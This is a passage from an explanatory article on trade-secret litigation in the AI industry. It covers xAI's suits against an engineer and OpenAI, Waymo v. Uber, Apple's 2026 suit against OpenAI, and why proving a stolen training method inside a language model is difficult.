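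Prosecutors have struggled with section 1831 in other cases too. According to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, they dropped a case mid-trial against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company accused of stealing DuPont's method for making white pigment. They won in 2021 against Xu Yanjun, who had tried to obtain aviation secrets from a GE engineer, but Xu was a Chinese intelligence officer, which made it much easier to show whom he meant to benefit.

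### xAI's lawsuits against an engineer and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied xAI's source code to a personal cloud account before leaving. A judge temporarily barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

In September xAI sued OpenAI as well. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI around the same time, and xAI accused two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code. Both had been in contact with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal. According to xAI, the recruiter sent Li a link to what appeared to be a cloud storage location, and Li uploaded the code the next day. xAI also alleged that Li had presented confidential information in a job interview.

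OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) disputes this. The company wrote that the link led to a portal for personnel paperwork, and that Li had uploaded the code to his own account, as xAI alleged. It said the interview presentation never took place. It also noted that, by xAI's account, Fraiture had deleted the code before he started at OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. Lin decided they did not. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the copying, or that anyone used the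 code after starting work at OpenAI.

xAI also argued that OpenAI was responsible for its employees' actions. An employer can be liable for what staff do as part of their jobs, but Li and Fraiture did not work for OpenAI when they allegedly copied the code.

xAI revised its complaint, and on 15 June Lin dismissed it for good, calling further attempts "futile". She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, xAI's chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

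Neither ruling cleared Li. Lin wrote in February that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees. xAI's suit against Li is a separate case, and no final judgment in it appears to be public, so the allegations against him remain unproven.

xAI's early success against Li may have weakened its case against OpenAI. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at the firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that because the court order kept Li from starting at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets there. xAI still made the right choice. Getting the code back before anyone can use it is worth more than a stronger lawsuit afterwards.

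### From the employee to the competitor

If Ines copied a file and then joined Tom's company, her old employer could probably prove the copying from its logs. To win against Tom's company, the old employer would also need evidence that the company had encouraged her to take the file, or had acquired or used it when it knew or had reason to know that the file was stolen. That evidence would all be on the competitor's computers.

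In a lawsuit, each side normally gets access to the other's relevant records during a stage called discovery. xAI's lawyers argued that they could not have evidence of encouragement before then, but Lin did not accept this. Requiring such evidence first makes sense, because if a few departures were enough to reach discovery, any AI company could search a competitor's files whenever it lost staff. But the requirement also means that a guilty company can escape liability if the people involved put little in writing.

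If Ines's employer writes to Tom's company and states exactly which file she copied and when, Tom's company can no longer claim that it had no reason to know about the copying. The letter must be accurate and specific, but it should not describe the secret itself. If Tom's company then checks its systems, removes the file and confirms that it has done so, the matter can end there.

Even under these rulings, a hiring company should ask what new staff bring with them, because deliberately ignoring obvious signs of theft can count as having reason to know of it. The precautions it should take when hiring also give it evidence of good faith.

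### Waymo and Uber

The evidence against a company was stronger in a case from the self-driving car industry. In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer in Google's self-driving project, downloaded about 14,000 files. He left in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving lorry company, which Uber agreed to buy that summer for a reported $680 million. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo.

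In December 2016 a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email that contained a drawing of an Uber circuit board. The board looked very much like Waymo's design for a laser sensor. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017.

Waymo had two pieces of evidence that xAI lacked. The drawing suggested that Uber had used Waymo's design, and a report that Uber had commissioned from a forensic firm while buying Otto found that Levandowski still had Google files. Uber fought to keep the report secret but lost. The report was evidence of what Uber knew, whereas xAI had only the timing of some messages and departures.

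Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial, so even this case never produced a verdict on whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Uber's chief executive expressed regret but said he did not believe that any of the secrets had reached Uber.

The judge had meanwhile referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft. He pleaded guilty to one. *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (Rosenblatt, 2020) reports that he was sentenced to 18 months in August 2020 after prosecutors called his conduct "brazen and shocking". The judge let him stay out of prison until the worst of the pandemic had passed, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

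### Finding a stolen method inside a model

Waymo could compare two circuit boards, but nobody can compare two language models that way. If Tom's company did use Ines's data mixture, training would spread its effects across billions of weights and mix them with the effects of different text and settings. The two models would behave differently even if the proportions were identical, and any similarity between them might have another cause.

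Tishler's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from Beck Reed Riden, attributes much of the difficulty of proving theft to developers not fully understanding their own models. That seems to be the smaller part of the difficulty, because even a perfect understanding of how a model answers questions would not reveal whether its developers thought of the data mixture themselves or heard about it from someone's romantic partner.

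The better evidence is in the developer's records. Ines's team probably ran dozens of experiments before it settled on the mixture, and a company that found the same one independently should have records of similar failed experiments. If the exact proportions appeared in Tom's company's files without any earlier tests, the company would have to explain where they came from. But Ines's employer could see those files only if its case reached discovery.

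Tishler describes how owners of other complicated technology have made progress in proving theft. In a 2019 case over self-driving software, WeRide sued AllRide, which WeRide's former chief executive had allegedly founded. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The judge ordered AllRide to stop using the disputed technology while the case continued. In 2020 he ruled against AllRide without a trial because it had destroyed evidence.

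In another case, a judge let the software company Autodesk proceed with its claim because a competitor's program contained the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

Both kinds of evidence are weaker in AI cases. Ten weeks is a long time in a field where several companies regularly release better models within a couple of months of each other. A data mixture has no bugs that an outsider could notice, and an unusual choice in the mixture may have come from a published paper.

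How much an outsider can tell depends on what the thief took:

- **Weights** are the easiest to recognise. An expert with access to both models can compare the numbers directly, and a strong match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.
- **Training data** can sometimes show up in a model's answers, because models memorise some rare passages. A company could add a few invented sentences to a private dataset and later check whether a competitor's model can complete them.
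- **Training methods** normally leave evidence only in the competitor's internal records.
- **Failed experiments** may leave no evidence at all, since Tom's company would simply never try the mixture that failed.

Knowledge of what does not work can also be a trade secret, but to prove its theft, the owner would have to show why a competitor did not do something, and few competitors record such reasons.

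### Apple and OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns consumer hardware, which is easier to compare than a trained model. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets* (South China Morning Post, 2026) names two former Apple employees among the defendants: Tang Yew Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer. *Apple calls OpenAI's hardware business 'rotten to its core'* (Bell, 2026) notes that Apple also sued io Products, the hardware company led by designer Jony Ive.

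Apple claims that a former employee kept a company laptop and used a flaw in its login system to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (The Irish Times, 2026). It also claims that employees brought prototypes to "show and tell" job interviews at OpenAI. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

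The number of hires does not prove theft by itself, as xAI's case over eight hires showed. The interviews matter more, because if OpenAI's staff asked candidates to bring prototypes, or examined them knowing what they were, that would be conduct by OpenAI itself, which Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. Apple's allegation that interviewers used its internal codenames would also help to show such conduct. If Apple can prove that a senior executive was involved, it would be harder for OpenAI to blame a few individuals.

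The court does not appear to have ruled yet on either side's claims, including OpenAI's accusation about the employee who went back to Apple.

Apple has previously sued a chip start-up, Rivos, that hired its engineers. In 2023 a judge dismissed most of Apple's trade secret claims but allowed Apple to revise them. The companies settled in 2024 after agreeing that examiners would search Rivos' systems for Apple's information. A settlement like this may suit AI companies better than a trial, because the owner of the secrets gets a chance to recover its files and the other company does not have to admit anything or show its research to a competitor.

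### How the cases compare

The delay in the table runs from the first known or alleged copying to the discovery that led to the case.

| Case | Tie | What the person took | How the owner found out | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Uber | An engineer whose new company Uber bought | About 14,000 files | A supplier's misdirected email | About a year | Settlement of about $245 million; guilty plea, 18-month sentence, pardon |
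| Ding | Undisclosed jobs at two Chinese companies | More than 2,000 pages of trade secrets | An outside tip about a public talk | 19 months | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage; both sides appealing |
| xAI and Li | A job offer from OpenAI | Source code (alleged) | xAI's security logs, by its account | Weeks | Temporary court order and a withdrawn job offer; no known final judgment |
| xAI and OpenAI | Eight people hired from xAI | Source code (alleged against two of them) | As above | Weeks | Dismissed for good |
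| Apple and OpenAI | Former employees and job interviews | Hardware files and prototypes (alleged) | Not publicly established | Not publicly established | Undecided |

Every case involves a job offer or an outside job, and none involves a romantic relationship, though partners may still leak secrets to each other. Every case also involves files or physical objects, which an owner can describe to a judge, so most lawsuits are bound to be about theft by copying. Luck also played a large part in the two convictions, since both thefts might have stayed secret for years without the email and the tip.

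### What lawsuits can deter

Suppose an engineer could gain $2 million by taking files to a new job, but would lose $5 million in earnings and legal costs if the old employer found out. Someone who cared only about money would leave the files alone if the chance of discovery were above 40%. A careful review of departing employees' logs might make discovery that likely.

Now suppose the engineer could gain the same amount by describing a method from memory, with a 1% chance that anyone could prove it. The potential loss would have to exceed $200 million to have the same effect, and almost no engineer has that much to lose. These figures are invented, but longer prison sentences can't make up for such a low chance of proof.

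Lawsuits can also influence hiring companies. Uber's settlement was expensive enough to make others hesitate to buy a start-up whose founder has brought files from a former employer. Lin's rulings give hiring companies a different incentive, because a company that can show it neither requested nor received secrets has a strong defence. Both should discourage managers from asking for secrets outright, but they will do little to stop a manager from listening when someone volunteers one.

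The threat of a lawsuit may also deter people from changing jobs lawfully. OpenAI accused xAI of suing to intimidate xAI's own staff into staying. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but Li did lose his job offer long before any trial, and other xAI employees will have noticed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets courts order a company that sues in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees. This gives a large competitor some protection, but it comes too late to help an engineer who needs a job now.

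A leak between partners is harder to take to court than any of these cases. If Ines's employer sued over her remark about the failed mixture, it would have to show that she made the remark, that Tom understood it was confidential, and that he or his company used it. The only witnesses would be Ines and Tom. Because they are unmarried, they would have to answer questions under oath, unless a truthful answer might expose them to prosecution. If they were married, they could usually refuse to reveal what they had said to each other in private. Either way, they might honestly not remember one sentence from a dinner eight months earlier.

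The employer would also have to describe the mixture precisely enough for a court to judge whether it was a secret. Judges can allow only lawyers and independent experts to see these details, but a company may reasonably hesitate to disclose its best methods in a lawsuit involving a competitor. Suing over a conversation at home would discourage other staff from reporting their ties.
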